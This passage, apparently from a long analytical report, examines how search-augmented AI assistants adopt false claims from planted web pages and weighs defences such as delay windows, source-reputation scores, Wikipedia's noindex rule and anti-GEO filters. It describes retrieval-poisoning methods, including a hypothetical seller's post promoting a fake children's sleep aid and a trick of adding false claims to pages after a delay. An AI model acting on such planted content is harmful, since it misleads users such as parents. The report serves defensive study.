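P(adopted) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted once retrieved)

as long as no model makes the same claim without the page. Zhang and colleagues measured both factors. The first three rows below come from their main test, and the last from a further 460 questions adapted from online communities about medical supplements.

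| System | Edited page retrieved | Claim adopted once retrieved | Claim adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM, supplement questions | 21.5% | 46.5% | 10.0% |

Co-STORM was almost as easy to mislead about supplements as about other subjects. The overall rate was a third as high because its varied questions retrieved the edited pages much less often.

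Even these rates overstate how often a new page would be retrieved, because in the main test the researchers chose existing pages that each system had already retrieved most often for the topic. A new comment on such a page benefits from the page's established place in the search results, which a new page on a new site lacks. Search engines still have to download the page again, though, and moderators may delete the comment first. The other studies made retrieval easier still. Chen, Ren and colleagues guaranteed that the first search returned the planted content. Zhu and colleagues' agents searched a collection that contained the false documents and found at least one for 72% to 98% of tasks.

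Suppose parents ask an assistant for a good sleep aid for children, without naming Ulvexa. The seller's post comes first in the results for 5% of these questions, between second and tenth for 35%, and nowhere for the remaining 60%. Take Luo and Chen's highest adoption rate for a single page in first place, 27%, and 3% for the lower places. The chance that an answer recommends Ulvexa is then

0.05 × 0.27 + 0.35 × 0.03 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.024

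or 2.4%. Someone who quoted the laboratory figure of 27% would overstate the risk elevenfold.

A rate of 2.4% also lengthens the time from publication to answer. If each question had an independent chance at that rate, it would take about 1 ÷ 0.024 ≈ 42 questions on average to get the first answer recommending Ulvexa. At ten such questions a day, that adds roughly four days after indexing. Real questions are not independent, since the same wording tends to bring up the same pages, so the first recommendation could come on the first day or never. The calculation also leaves out parents who ask about Ulvexa by name. For them the post would probably come first every time, and only the model's judgement would protect them.

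### Which models the tests cover

None of the studies tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which was already several generations old in May 2026. The two June studies tested models that were current then, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 and Google to Gemini 4. The Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models in the June and July studies are older than the Qwen3.8 that Hu and colleagues tested in October. Claude Sonnet 5, which Caville and colleagues tested, has replaced Sonnet 4.6 and was still in service that autumn.

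More capable models were not reliably more resistant in these tests, so newer models may not have solved the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended Luo and Chen's fake brands three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, though it did better than Flash against the attacks by Chen, Ren and colleagues. Of the three models that ran Zhu and colleagues' agents, the middle one in a general ranking of ability adopted the fewest false conclusions.

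## Delay windows and the trade-off between freshness and vetting

Companies that run search-augmented assistants could set a delay window, a fixed period during which an assistant may not use a new page, or may use it only with a warning. This would give people time to check new pages, since companies can't rely on a model to recognise false ones. Some false pages disappear during the delay, but the assistant also has to do without true pages from the last few days.

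### What new pages are worth

Web search helps models a great deal with facts that change. Hu and colleagues asked 13 models their 144 questions, with and without web search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
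| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.4 gained 21.5 points from being able to search at all. A delay window would remove only part of that gain, because the assistant could still use every page older than the window. Most of the facts in these questions change over days or weeks. With a four-day window, the assistant would be out of date about 13% of the time (four days in thirty) on a fact that changes once a month, and about 1% of the time on a fact that changes once a year.

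AI assistants can get breaking news wrong. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired asked the free, default versions of several assistants about it, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that reports of it were probably due to misinformation. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, adds that Claude and Google's assistant got the story right.

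Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web, so why don't they* reports that Wired called such answers "expected behavior" because of the models' knowledge cutoffs. That can't be the whole explanation for Perplexity, whose main business is searching the web. One question on one morning doesn't show how often such failures occur, but it shows the harm that a badly designed delay window, which excludes new pages on purpose, could cause. An assistant that ignores the morning's pages without accounting for the gap may tell users that a true report is false. It would do much less damage if it stated the date of the newest page it may use.

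### When waiting pays

A simple model shows how long a wait should be. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from any of the studies. It needs four quantities:

- *p* is the share of new pages that are bad.
- *h* is the harm of using a bad page in an answer.
- *v* is the value of using a good one.
- *S*(*t*) is the share of bad pages that are still online at time *t* after publication.

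Assume that good pages stay online and that the assistant can't tell the two apart. For each page originally published, using whatever is still online at time *t* brings an average benefit of *v*(1 − *p*) and an average harm of *hpS*(*t*). Using the pages pays once the harm is smaller than the benefit:

*S*(*t*) < *v*(1 − *p*) / (*hp*)

Now suppose that moderators, hosts and others remove bad pages at a constant rate *r*, so that *S*(*t*) = e^(−*rt*). Setting the two sides equal and solving for *t* gives the best wait:

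*t* = ln(*hp* / (*v*(1 − *p*))) / *r*

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the assistant should use new pages at once.

Suppose an assistant finds 100 new pages about children's medicines, of which two are false, and that using a false page does 200 times as much harm as using a true one does good. Using all the pages immediately brings 98 units of benefit and 400 of harm. If half of the remaining false pages disappear every two days, waiting four days leaves an average of half a false page and reduces the harm to 100 units, nearly equal to the benefit. Waiting eight days reduces the harm to 25 units, well below the benefit. The formula puts the break-even point at 4.1 days.

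The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 days |
| A false page does 2,000 times as much harm as a true one does good | 10.7 days |
| 10% of new pages are false | 8.9 days |
| Half of the false pages disappear every 20 days | 41 days |
| A false page does 40 times as much harm as a true one does good | No wait |

The wait grows by less than a week if false pages are ten times as harmful, but becomes ten times longer if removal is ten times slower. An operator setting a delay window therefore needs to know how fast bad pages are removed more than exactly how harmful they are. The last row also gives a reason not to use the same window for every subject. A wrong football score hurts hardly anyone, so an assistant might as well use the newest pages about football, even if it delays pages about medicines.

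A warning can replace much of the wait. If a note such as "this page appeared this morning and nobody else has confirmed it" cut the harm of a false page by 80% and the value of a true one by 20%, the best wait in the example would fall from four days to about an hour and a half. Nobody knows whether real warnings work that well. Guerra and colleagues counted how often assistants gave them, but did not measure whether readers heeded them.

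### How a wait can fail

Waiting is useless if nobody inspects the pages in the meantime. The formula holds only if every bad page eventually comes down, and many don't. In the example, if more than about 24% of false pages stay online for good, no wait is long enough. The planted pages in both field experiments were still reaching answers more than a week after publication, so a four-day window would have delayed those results without preventing them. Those pages were harmless, so nobody had much reason to complain about them, and a page that steals bank passwords would probably come down sooner. But the Ulvexa post may also draw few complaints, because a parent who believes it won't report it and a doctor who would object may never see it.

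A removal also has to reach the assistant. If the assistant downloads a page on day one, waits four days and then answers from its stored copy, it will repeat a post that the host deleted on day two. Chen and colleagues found copies that lasted this long at Anthropic. The assistant therefore needs to download the page again when the delay window ends.

News loses much of its value during the wait. If the value of a good page halves every week, the best wait in the example grows from 4.1 to 5.7 days, and by then the page has lost 43% of its value. If the value halves every day, it falls faster than the number of false pages, so waiting makes the balance worse, and a page that isn't worth using immediately won't become worth using later. The operator must then either use breaking news with little vetting or not answer from it at all.

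An attacker can also publish a harmless page, wait until the delay window has passed, and then add the false claim. Because neither a page's publication date nor its update date shows how old a particular claim is, the delay should be measured from when a crawler first sees the passage containing the claim. Unlike reading a date, this requires the operator to keep earlier versions of every page.

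### English Wikipedia's 90-day rule

English Wikipedia uses a "noindex" tag to ask search engines to leave out each new article until a volunteer has reviewed it or 90 days have passed. Articles by experienced editors with "autopatrolled" status are exempt. Google follows Wikipedia's live feed of changes and often indexes new articles within minutes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reviewed new articles not indexed on Google*, a discussion among Wikipedia's engineers. Without the tag, a hoax could appear in search results before any reviewer had seen it.

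An article that nobody reviews within 90 days becomes available to search engines, so the usefulness of the delay depends on how quickly reviewers work. Wikipedia tells authors that volunteers review articles in no specific order and that an article may wait several months. In an older discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, a volunteer who wanted to keep unreviewed articles out of search engines counted about 750 authorised reviewers, of whom only around 100 did a significant amount of reviewing. According to Wikipedia's New pages patrol newsletter, an October drive cut the backlog from 11,626 articles to 7,609, but 13,650 were waiting when the next drive began in January 2024.

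Articles without obvious problems usually get through the queue sooner. This works well for honest authors, but a careful hoaxer's fluent article with plausible references could also get through long before an accurate but clumsy one.

Data on how quickly false material disappears from Wikipedia are mostly old. In 2004, Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave found that half of the mass deletions they studied lasted less than three minutes. In 2016, Srijan Kumar, West and Leskovec found that editors detect most hoax articles quickly, but that a small number survive for a long time and pick up many links from the rest of the web. Most bad pages are therefore removed almost at once and the rest very slowly, rather than at the constant rate the model assumes. Waiting an hour or a day avoids most of the false pages that waiting alone can avoid, and waiting weeks longer helps only if a reviewer uses the time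 to check the references. Both studies predate the language models that have made plausible articles easy to write.

The rule applies only to new articles. Edits to old articles can show up in Google's results within minutes, so someone can avoid the delay by planting a false date in an old article.

Each search engine can choose whether to obey the tag, according to Wikipedia's page on controlling search engine indexing. The tag also doesn't prevent an assistant from opening an article when a user pastes in its address.

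Holding a page back can delay it much longer than intended. A new user's article about the Nova Scotia Guard went up on 1 July 2025, and a volunteer reviewed it on 6 September. In February 2026, Google still didn't return it, although the search engine DuckDuckGo did. One of the engineers suspects that Google visits such articles within minutes, finds the tag and rarely checks again whether it has been removed. On 31 March 2026, the engineer gave Google a full list of English Wikipedia's pages, and roughly 300,000 pages entered the index between 3 and 6 April. The timing fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because nobody has established how many of those pages had ever carried the tag. An assistant with a delay window could make the same mistake if it marked a page as too new and never checked it again.

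### Minimum ages for software packages

Many programmers have recently adopted delay windows. A package is reusable code that other programs download from a public registry such as npm, often automatically and in the latest version. An attacker who takes over a popular package can publish a malicious version under its trusted name. This happened in March 2026 to axios, a package with more than 100 million downloads a week. *Patch Fast, But Let It Bake* (Heffner, 2026) reports that the malicious version infected its first machine about 89 seconds after release.

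A minimum release age makes the installing software ignore any version younger than a set number of days. Willison (2026) lists seven major installation tools that added or extended this setting between September 2025 and February 2026, the last being npm's own. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, describes the same change in services that propose updates automatically. One such service, Renovate, now makes npm packages wait three days in its recommended configuration unless users opt out. Another, Depfu, had offered a wait of a few days to a month since 2019, but advertised it as a way to receive fewer update requests and didn't mention security.

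Schneider (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns*, recommends waiting seven days, because most attacks of this kind rely on the short gap between publication and detection. Schneider, a security consultant, writes that such delays have worked for clients "at zero cost", but this is one practitioner's experience. An executive quoted by ReversingLabs points out that staying on old versions slows the response when someone discloses a flaw in one of them, since the fix also arrives as a new version. To limit this problem, several tools let users exempt packages they trust, and Dependabot, another update service, can apply different waits to major and minor releases.

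Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting before adopting a new release assumes somebody will eventually notice if it is bad. Sonatype sells a product that inspects releases directly, so it has a reason to play down waiting, but the point is correct. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* adds that scanners detect a malicious package only if they have a rule for what the attacker did, and that accidental flaws can outlast any wait. Attackers have also changed old releases. Schneider reports that on 24 June 2026, one group rewrote the version labels of a widely used release tool so that an established label pointed to new code. A rule that checked only the label's age would have let that code through.

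Delay windows still suit packages much better than web pages. Security companies scan new releases as they appear, so a project that waits a week benefits from their checks even if nobody else installs the code in the meantime. Scanners can look for what malicious code does, such as sending passwords to a stranger, but the Ulvexa post only has to contain false information, which gives them no such behavior to detect. A programmer who waits can use last week's version, which usually still works, whereas on the morning of Maduro's capture, web pages from the week before gave the wrong answer.

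### Newly registered domains

Many companies' web filters can block domain names that are only a few weeks old. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, counts a domain as newly registered for 32 days after its registration or a change of owner. If a change of owner didn't count, a criminal could avoid the block by buying an old domain.

The rule suits phishing because criminals often register a domain, use it briefly and abandon it once security companies list it. An assistant with this rule might have left out cloned shops like those that imitated Russell & Bromley, at least for their first month. It would also have held back Yesilyurt's mass-produced statistics pages, because they were on a newly bought domain.

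Most of the planted pages that reached AI answers would have passed a check on domain age, because they were on established posting platforms or an old domain. Guerra and colleagues' new sites on GitHub Pages would probably have passed too, since such sites normally share GitHub's long-established domain. Hacked university websites also have old domains. Blocking young domains would push attackers towards other people's sites, where the block offers no protection, and would shut out honest newcomers such as a relief fund that sets up a website after an earthquake.

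### Google's limits on AI answers about news

Google has mostly restricted which questions get an AI answer, rather than the age of the pages used to answer them. Its AI Overviews reached all US users in May 2024 and soon produced advice to put glue on pizza. *AI Overviews*, Google's explanation of these errors, traced another one to a data void. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks a person should eat, and one of the few pages on the subject was satire republished by a geological software company. Google responded by improving its detection of nonsensical questions, drawing less on humour and satire, and limiting user-written content where it could mislead. It also said it aimed not to show AI Overviews for "hard news topics, where freshness and factuality are important".

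The limits on data voids do not catch every case, since Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking got into AI Overviews in February 2026. Jaffer Zaidi, Google's vice president of news partnerships, repeated the company's position on news at a conference in May 2025, saying that AI Overviews are "purposefully not triggered for hard news queries".

The first large study came from NewzDash, which sells search data to news publishers. It found no AI Overview on 96.1% of trending news searches, Search Engine Journal reported. Later results, listed in the table, vary widely. They come from ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), from NewzDash's figures in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026), and from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which covered 55,393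 trending searches.

| Source | Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| ADM+S Centre, Australia, April to June 2025 | Political issues, elections, politicians and political news | Nearly half |
| NewzDash, March 2026 | Breaking news and major headlines | 5.4% |
| NewzDash, March 2026 | National news | 14.4% |
| NewzDash, March 2026 | Health | 60.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, US, March and April 2026 | Trending politics searches | 7.5% |
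| Xu and colleagues | All trending searches | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches phrased as questions | 64.7% |

The choice of searches probably explains most of the disagreement. The Australian study included long-running political issues, which got fuller summaries than current political news did. Most trending searches are short, such as a name or two team names, and only 9.5% of those not phrased as questions got an AI Overview. Someone who types a politician's name during a scandal will therefore usually see ordinary links, but may be much more likely to get an AI answer by asking whether the politician has resigned. Xu and colleagues don't report the share for political questions separately, so it isn't clear how much of the caution about politics remains when a user asks a full question.

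The restriction isn't complete even for major events. Xu and colleagues found that the share of searches with an AI Overview jumped briefly around events such as the Oscars and the launch of the Artemis II moon mission. In Seer Interactive's test, AI Overviews reported Lindsey Vonn's crash on the day it happened. Google may not count sport and entertainment as hard news, which would be reasonable because most errors about them do little harm.

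Google's handling of breaking news once looked much like a delay window. AI Overviews were typically absent when a story broke and appeared later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026). Nobody seems to have measured how long the gap lasted. The same article reports that AI Overviews were appearing earlier by March 2026, and gives two examples, one about a baseball player and one about a car maker. Two examples can't establish a trend, and AI Overviews were still uncommon on headline searches that month, at 5.4% according to NewzDash.

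Since then, Google has put more news inside its AI answers. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announced in May 2026 that some questions about developing topics would get a short introduction followed by a prominent row of articles. By July, the row of news articles called Top Stories was appearing inside some AI Overviews. *Top Stories in AI Overviews* (Shehata, 2026) reports that the row was inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of the US results with Top Stories that NewzDash tracked, and in 11.2% of those on breaking news and major headlines. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 5.4% from March because they aren't shares of all searches. They do mean that at least one in nine of the tracked results with Top Stories on breaking news and major headlines also had an AI Overview.

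This format is a compromise between answering and waiting. The reader gets some context and can compare several newsrooms' reports, which helps if the short introduction is wrong. The format doesn't help much in a data void, where there may be only one article to show. A chatbot that refuses to answer has less to fall back on than a search page, which can always show its ordinary results.

In November 2026, Google published a longer description of how it chooses the pages behind its AI answers. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the steps, which start from Google's ordinary index, including its freshness signals, and include no minimum age for a page. When a search gets no AI answer, Google doesn't tell users whether it found too little reliable material, had a technical problem or chose not to answer. The Australian researchers found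 that it sometimes showed only a message that an AI Overview was not available, most often for searches about political figures and sensitive topics. A message that reports were still coming in would be more useful and would also warn people against trusting the first page they find.

### No known test in an assistant

No published study seems to have tested a delay window in a search-augmented assistant. The closest recent work concerns systems that search the news and then estimate the probability of future events. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) examines whether such a system can withstand a single fake news article. It tests a filter, in which the forecasting model judges each article after retrieval, and a method that divides the articles so that no single one can influence every intermediate answer. Both gave only partial protection and had major drawbacks. Neither delays the use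 of new articles, and a delay would be hard to try in forecasting because forecasts made without the latest news are often of little use.

Hu and colleagues' experiments offer a further hint that dates can't replace vetting. Ranking pages by a combined score for relevance and time before giving the best ones to GPT-5.4-mini lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points on the mixture that included republished and fabricated pages. Having a reasoning model judge each page helped GPT-5.4-mini but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%, so that isn't a safe substitute for waiting either.

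A proper test could run several copies of one assistant with delay windows of zero, one, three and seven days, and ask them all the same questions every day. The researchers would count the false claims each copy repeated and the true developments it missed. They would also have to record when each false page came down and who removed it, since the benefit of waiting depends on that. Real scam pages from a company that tracks them would be more informative than planted pages like those of Liu and colleagues, because moderators have little reason to remove a harmless invention. If the researchers used real scam pages, they would have to keep the assistants' answers away from the public.

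## Source reputation as a defence

A delay window treats a national newspaper and an unknown blog alike. An operator could instead use source reputation, a score or class based on the record of a publisher, domain or author. The assistant could then use a new article from a reliable newspaper immediately, and rely less on sources with a poor record or none.

### Where a score enters the path

The strictest measure is an exclusion list, which stops a page from reaching the model. The list can block known bad sites or allow only approved ones. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a filter that works much like a list of approved sites. It keeps up to three relevant pages whose domains have a trust score of at least 0.7. A domain missing from the ratings scores 0, so the filter excludes its pages.

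A gentler option is to include the score in the ranking. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each page's similarity to the question by a weight for its source type, such as 0.90 for a government site, 0.50 for a blog and 0.35 for an unknown source. Suppose the Ulvexa blog post has a similarity of 0.9 to a parent's question, and a government page about children's sleep has 0.4. The post still ranks first, with 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 against 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36. If the system classed the blog as unknown, the post's score would drop to 0.315 and it would rank second, but an assistant that reads ten pages would still read it.

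The researchers tested the method on 120 health documents, ten of them false. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of false ones fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. The test also favoured the method, because every false document was correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-written. A false document labelled as a more reputable source would avoid the penalty.

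The system can also show the score to the model. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a design that ranks pages by a weighted average of trust and relevance, then includes each page's trust score in the prompt with an instruction to rely more on pages with higher scores.

Models respond to information about sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, attributed to different named sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, although repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. The newspapers were also invented, with names like "The [place] Herald", so the name alone produced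 the preference. Russian front sites such as the "Boston Times" could benefit from it too. A source label protects against such sites only if the operator has checked who runs them.

An assistant can also show the label to the user, such as "personal blog, first seen this week" beside a link. This doesn't exclude any sites, but it works only if readers notice the label and act on it, and none of these studies tested whether they do.

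### A weighted vote, step by step

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability from how often sources agree, so nobody has to rate them by hand. Their system first works through a set of factual questions. It answers each question several times, using only one source's documents each time, and holds a vote in which all sources count equally. It then calculates each source's reliability:

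*w* = the source's answers that match the winning answer ÷ all answers the source gave

Replies of "I don't know" don't count as answers. With *N* sources, the system takes *w*, how often a source agrees with the winning answers, and converts it into a voting weight, *v* = *N* × *w* − 1. It then repeats the votes with the new weights until they settle. A source with *w* below 1/*N* gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

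When a user asks a question, the system adds up the weights of the sources supporting each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest total. To save computing time, it consults only the most reliable relevant sources, usually four.

In one of the researchers' examples, the question is when season 8 of the TV series *Shameless* comes back. Three of the six sources gave no answer. The table shows the other three, with weights calculated for *N* = 6.

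| Answer | Estimated reliability | Voting weight |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| November 2018 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| November 2017 | 0.89 | 4.34 |

A plain majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. The weighted vote picks 2017, with 4.34 against 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the reliability estimate on real claims by two politicians and by an X account that posts breaking news, using Google News for the comparison. For one politician, the estimate was 17.5%, close to the 16.5% of claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated true. For the other, it was 53.9%, compared with PolitiFact's 60.6%. The system correctly judged 95% and 93% of the politicians' claims but only 80% of the X account's posts, which the researchers attribute to a lack of other sources on such recent news.

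Groups of sites that repeat the same falsehoods across many questions could also raise one another's scores, because the scores measure agreement rather than truth. In a data void, there may be only one source. If only the seller's blog has an answer about Ulvexa, that answer wins with any positive weight, unless the operator sets a minimum weight for answering.

A search engine's own ranking is a measure of reliability that takes less work to obtain. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) selects the largest group of pages that don't contradict one another, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked pages. In a test with GPT-4o-mini and ten pages per question about current events, an injected instruction in the top page cut the accuracy of a system without the defence from 77% to 49%. With the defence, accuracy was 76% when there was no attack, 70% with the instruction in the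 top page and 76% with it in the tenth.

The method assumes that attackers seldom reach the top of the results. That assumption is reasonable for well-covered subjects but not for data voids. Luo and Chen often found a user-written page ranked first.

### Reputation that belongs to someone else

According to its spam policies, Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain. This makes sense for a newspaper whose editors apply the same standards to every article, but much less for Medium or YouTube, where a hospital and the seller of Ulvexa can publish under the same domain. The seller's new claim benefits from the platform's reputation, which may partly explain why posts on favoured platforms did so much better in the field experiments than unsubmitted pages on new sites. If an operator lowers the platform's score to stop the seller, the hospital's posts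 drop too.

Mochizuki and Noguchi argue that an assessment of a page must consider who published it and how hard it is to publish on that site, not just the page's look or wording. They cite Doppelganger, an operation that copied the designs of real news media for more than 700 fake news websites.

Scoring the author would distinguish the hospital from the seller, but someone else can gain control of an account. The vendor in the $14 test purchase posted from established accounts. Hwang and colleagues warn that hackers can also take over a reliable account. The account then keeps its old score until the next update.

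Most authors also have too little history for a meaningful score. As an illustration, suppose a system gives every new author a score of 0.5 and treats it as the result of ten earlier claims, five of them true:

score = (5 + true claims) ÷ (10 + all claims checked)

An author with 90 true claims out of 100 scores 95 ÷ 110 = 0.86. A new author with three true claims out of three scores 8 ÷ 13 = 0.62. If the system requires 0.8, a new author needs 15 true claims in a row. That is a lot for a witness with one thing to report, but the seller of Ulvexa could use a language model to write 15 accurate posts about bedtime in a few minutes.

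*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a system that rates a site from its articles without being given the site's name. The system checks each article for accuracy, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. An article published *k* years before the site's newest one gets a weight of 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). If a site published 40 accurate articles last year and 10 false ones this year, the false ones are 20% of the articles but 10 ÷ (10 + 20) = 33% of the total weight.

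This weighting raised the accuracy of the predicted factuality ratings from 90% to 95% on 300 sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check had assessed. But those sites averaged 84 articles each, and the seller's blog may have only one. The system also checks the accuracy of claims by searching Google, which returns little to compare them with in a data void.

### Defences against malicious GEO

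A system can also judge the text of a single page, which requires no history. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, built such a defence against pages rewritten to make AI models more likely to use them. For each question, they took ten ordinary web pages and rewrote one with seven published GEO methods. A ranking model then chose five of the ten pages, and an assistant wrote an answer from them. The attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a source.

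Their defence has two parts. They trained the ranking model to place other versions and other useful pages above the rewritten one. They also had an AI model compare successful and failed answers and write advice on when to distrust a source, which goes into the assistant's prompt. They built the defence from 36 cases covering three of the GEO methods and tested it on 616 cases covering all seven. The table shows how often answers used the rewritten page. It also shows how much they used honest pages, compared with undefended answers to the same questions with no rewritten page.

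| Model and defence | Rewritten page used | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five models, no defence | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Average of five models, full defence | 6.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.5, no defence | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5, general warning in the prompt | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5, trained ranking only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.5, written advice only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5, full defence | 5.0% | 86.7% |

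The general warning mostly made GPT-5.5 use fewer sources of every kind. The trained ranking provided nearly all the protection and barely affected honest pages. An AI judge rated the quality of the answers only 0.01 points lower on average. These figures come from questions where one of the ten pages had been rewritten, but most real questions may have no rewritten pages.

The test's definition of an attack is also debatable. The rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals, so a "successful" attack did not mislead anyone about the facts. Without a defence, the answers used the rewritten page about half the time, which is also the chance that a page picked at random from the ten would be among the five the assistant reads. The defence may therefore push rewritten pages well below where they would have ranked if left unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation and manipulation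 differ in intent, not method. If a clinic hired a GEO consultant to improve an accurate page, the defence would demote that page just as it would a manipulator's.

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for sales techniques instead. An AI judge scores each text for five of them: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. The system moves any flagged item to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so the seller can appeal.

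The researchers tested the system on 1,152 attacks, mostly in Amazon product listings, that an automated attacker had refined over several attempts. The system cut the share of attacked items that reached the top three from 57% to 6.7%. It caught 90% of the attacks that imitated reasoning and 96% of those that imitated reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. On ordinary web passages, it caught only 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the review attacks. A simple check of the text's length did almost as well overall, because most attacks were much longer than honest listings, but it failed once the researchers shortened the attacks.

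An error rate of 1.2% is low in a test, but it would produce many false alarms across the web. If one page in a thousand were manipulative, a million pages would include 1,000 manipulative ones, and the system would catch about 930 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 12,000 honest pages, or 13 for every manipulative page it caught.

The system is designed not to check whether claims are true. It caught every text with fake popularity claims, but only 3% of those with added statistics and 2% of those that just sounded more confident. An Ulvexa post that was measured in tone and cited a made-up trial of 400 children would probably get through. TopCited.ai, a company listed among the researchers' affiliations, already uses the system.

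Asking a model how credible a page seems is not a reliable substitute for source reputation. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three models rated AI-generated narratives and genuine information on a seven-point scale. The genuine texts scored only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher, and the generated ones scored above the midpoint on average. Some of the generated texts may have been accurate, so the gap doesn't measure how often the models missed a falsehood.

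### What honest newcomers lose

A filter that gives unrated domains a score of 0 treats a new local newspaper like a known scam site. The filter would have kept out the page that falsely credited "Edward Crabtree" with disarming a gunman at Bondi Beach. But if a witness had posted the real man's name on a new blog, the filter would have kept that name out too, until an established outlet repeated it.

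This drawback is harder to avoid in data voids, where the first correction often comes from a source as obscure as the falsehood. A paediatrician who starts a blog to warn parents about Ulvexa has no more of a track record than the seller. An assistant that excludes both can say nothing about the product, which is safer than recommending it but leaves parents without the only useful warning.

Scientific results often appear on a preprint server months before a journal publishes them. Scoring the server would raise or lower a real discovery and the bixonimania papers equally. Scoring the authors would have caught the fictitious Izgubljenovic, who had no earlier work, but would also penalise a doctoral student's first paper.

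Asking a language model to rate unfamiliar sites doesn't help much either. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an audit by Yang and Menczer in which larger models often refused to rate lesser-known sites and smaller ones made more mistakes. In their own comparison, an older method that relied on the model's existing knowledge made most of its errors on the 30 newest sites.

An operator could reserve one of every ten places for an unrated source and label it unrated. This would give the paediatrician a chance to be read and to build a record, but it would give the seller the same chance, so protecting readers from the seller would depend on the label.

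### Google's rules on manipulating AI answers

Google used to define spam as web content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems in order to rank highly. On 15 May 2026, it added attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google called this a clarification, and the rules did not change. According to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, anyone who uses spam tactics to get a brand into an AI Overview now risks action against the site, which may rank lower or disappear from the results.

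Google made the change three months after the BBC's hot-dog story, but said only that it wanted to make clear that the policies cover all of Search. The timing alone doesn't show that the story prompted the change.

Several of the rules match campaigns that investigators have found. They prohibit hidden text, hacked pages, mass-produced pages, and old domains bought and reused for their ranking. They also classify fake customer-support details as fraud, which covers the false phone numbers in *Dark Sourcery*.

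Google's site reputation policy applies when an outsider's content appears on a site mainly to exploit that site's established ranking, such as a page about the "best casinos" on a medical site. Outside the European Economic Area, Google may penalise such pages. Within it, Google may instead treat that part of the site as separate, so that over time it ranks on its own merits.

However, the policy exempts press-release services and sites designed for user-written content, such as forums. These are the sites where strangers can post most easily. Google has a separate rule against spam by users, but to enforce it, Google has to recognise each post as spam, and the Ulvexa post may look like an ordinary blog post.

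### Other companies' controls

Microsoft's guidelines for website owners prohibit prompt injection aimed at Bing's language models, and Bing may demote or remove sites that try it. This rule doesn't cover false claims.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity let developers restrict searches to chosen websites. A hospital could use this to build an assistant that reads only medical sources. The developer has to decide which sites to trust. The setting is also not evidence of how the companies' own apps weigh a site's record.

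*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited Wikipedia most often. The second most-cited site was Reddit for GPT-4o and the medical database PubMed for GPT-5. OpenAI may have begun to favour stronger sources, but a change in the search queries could have had the same effect. Perplexity cited the news agency AFP's fact-checking site most, and Qwen Chat cited Facebook most.

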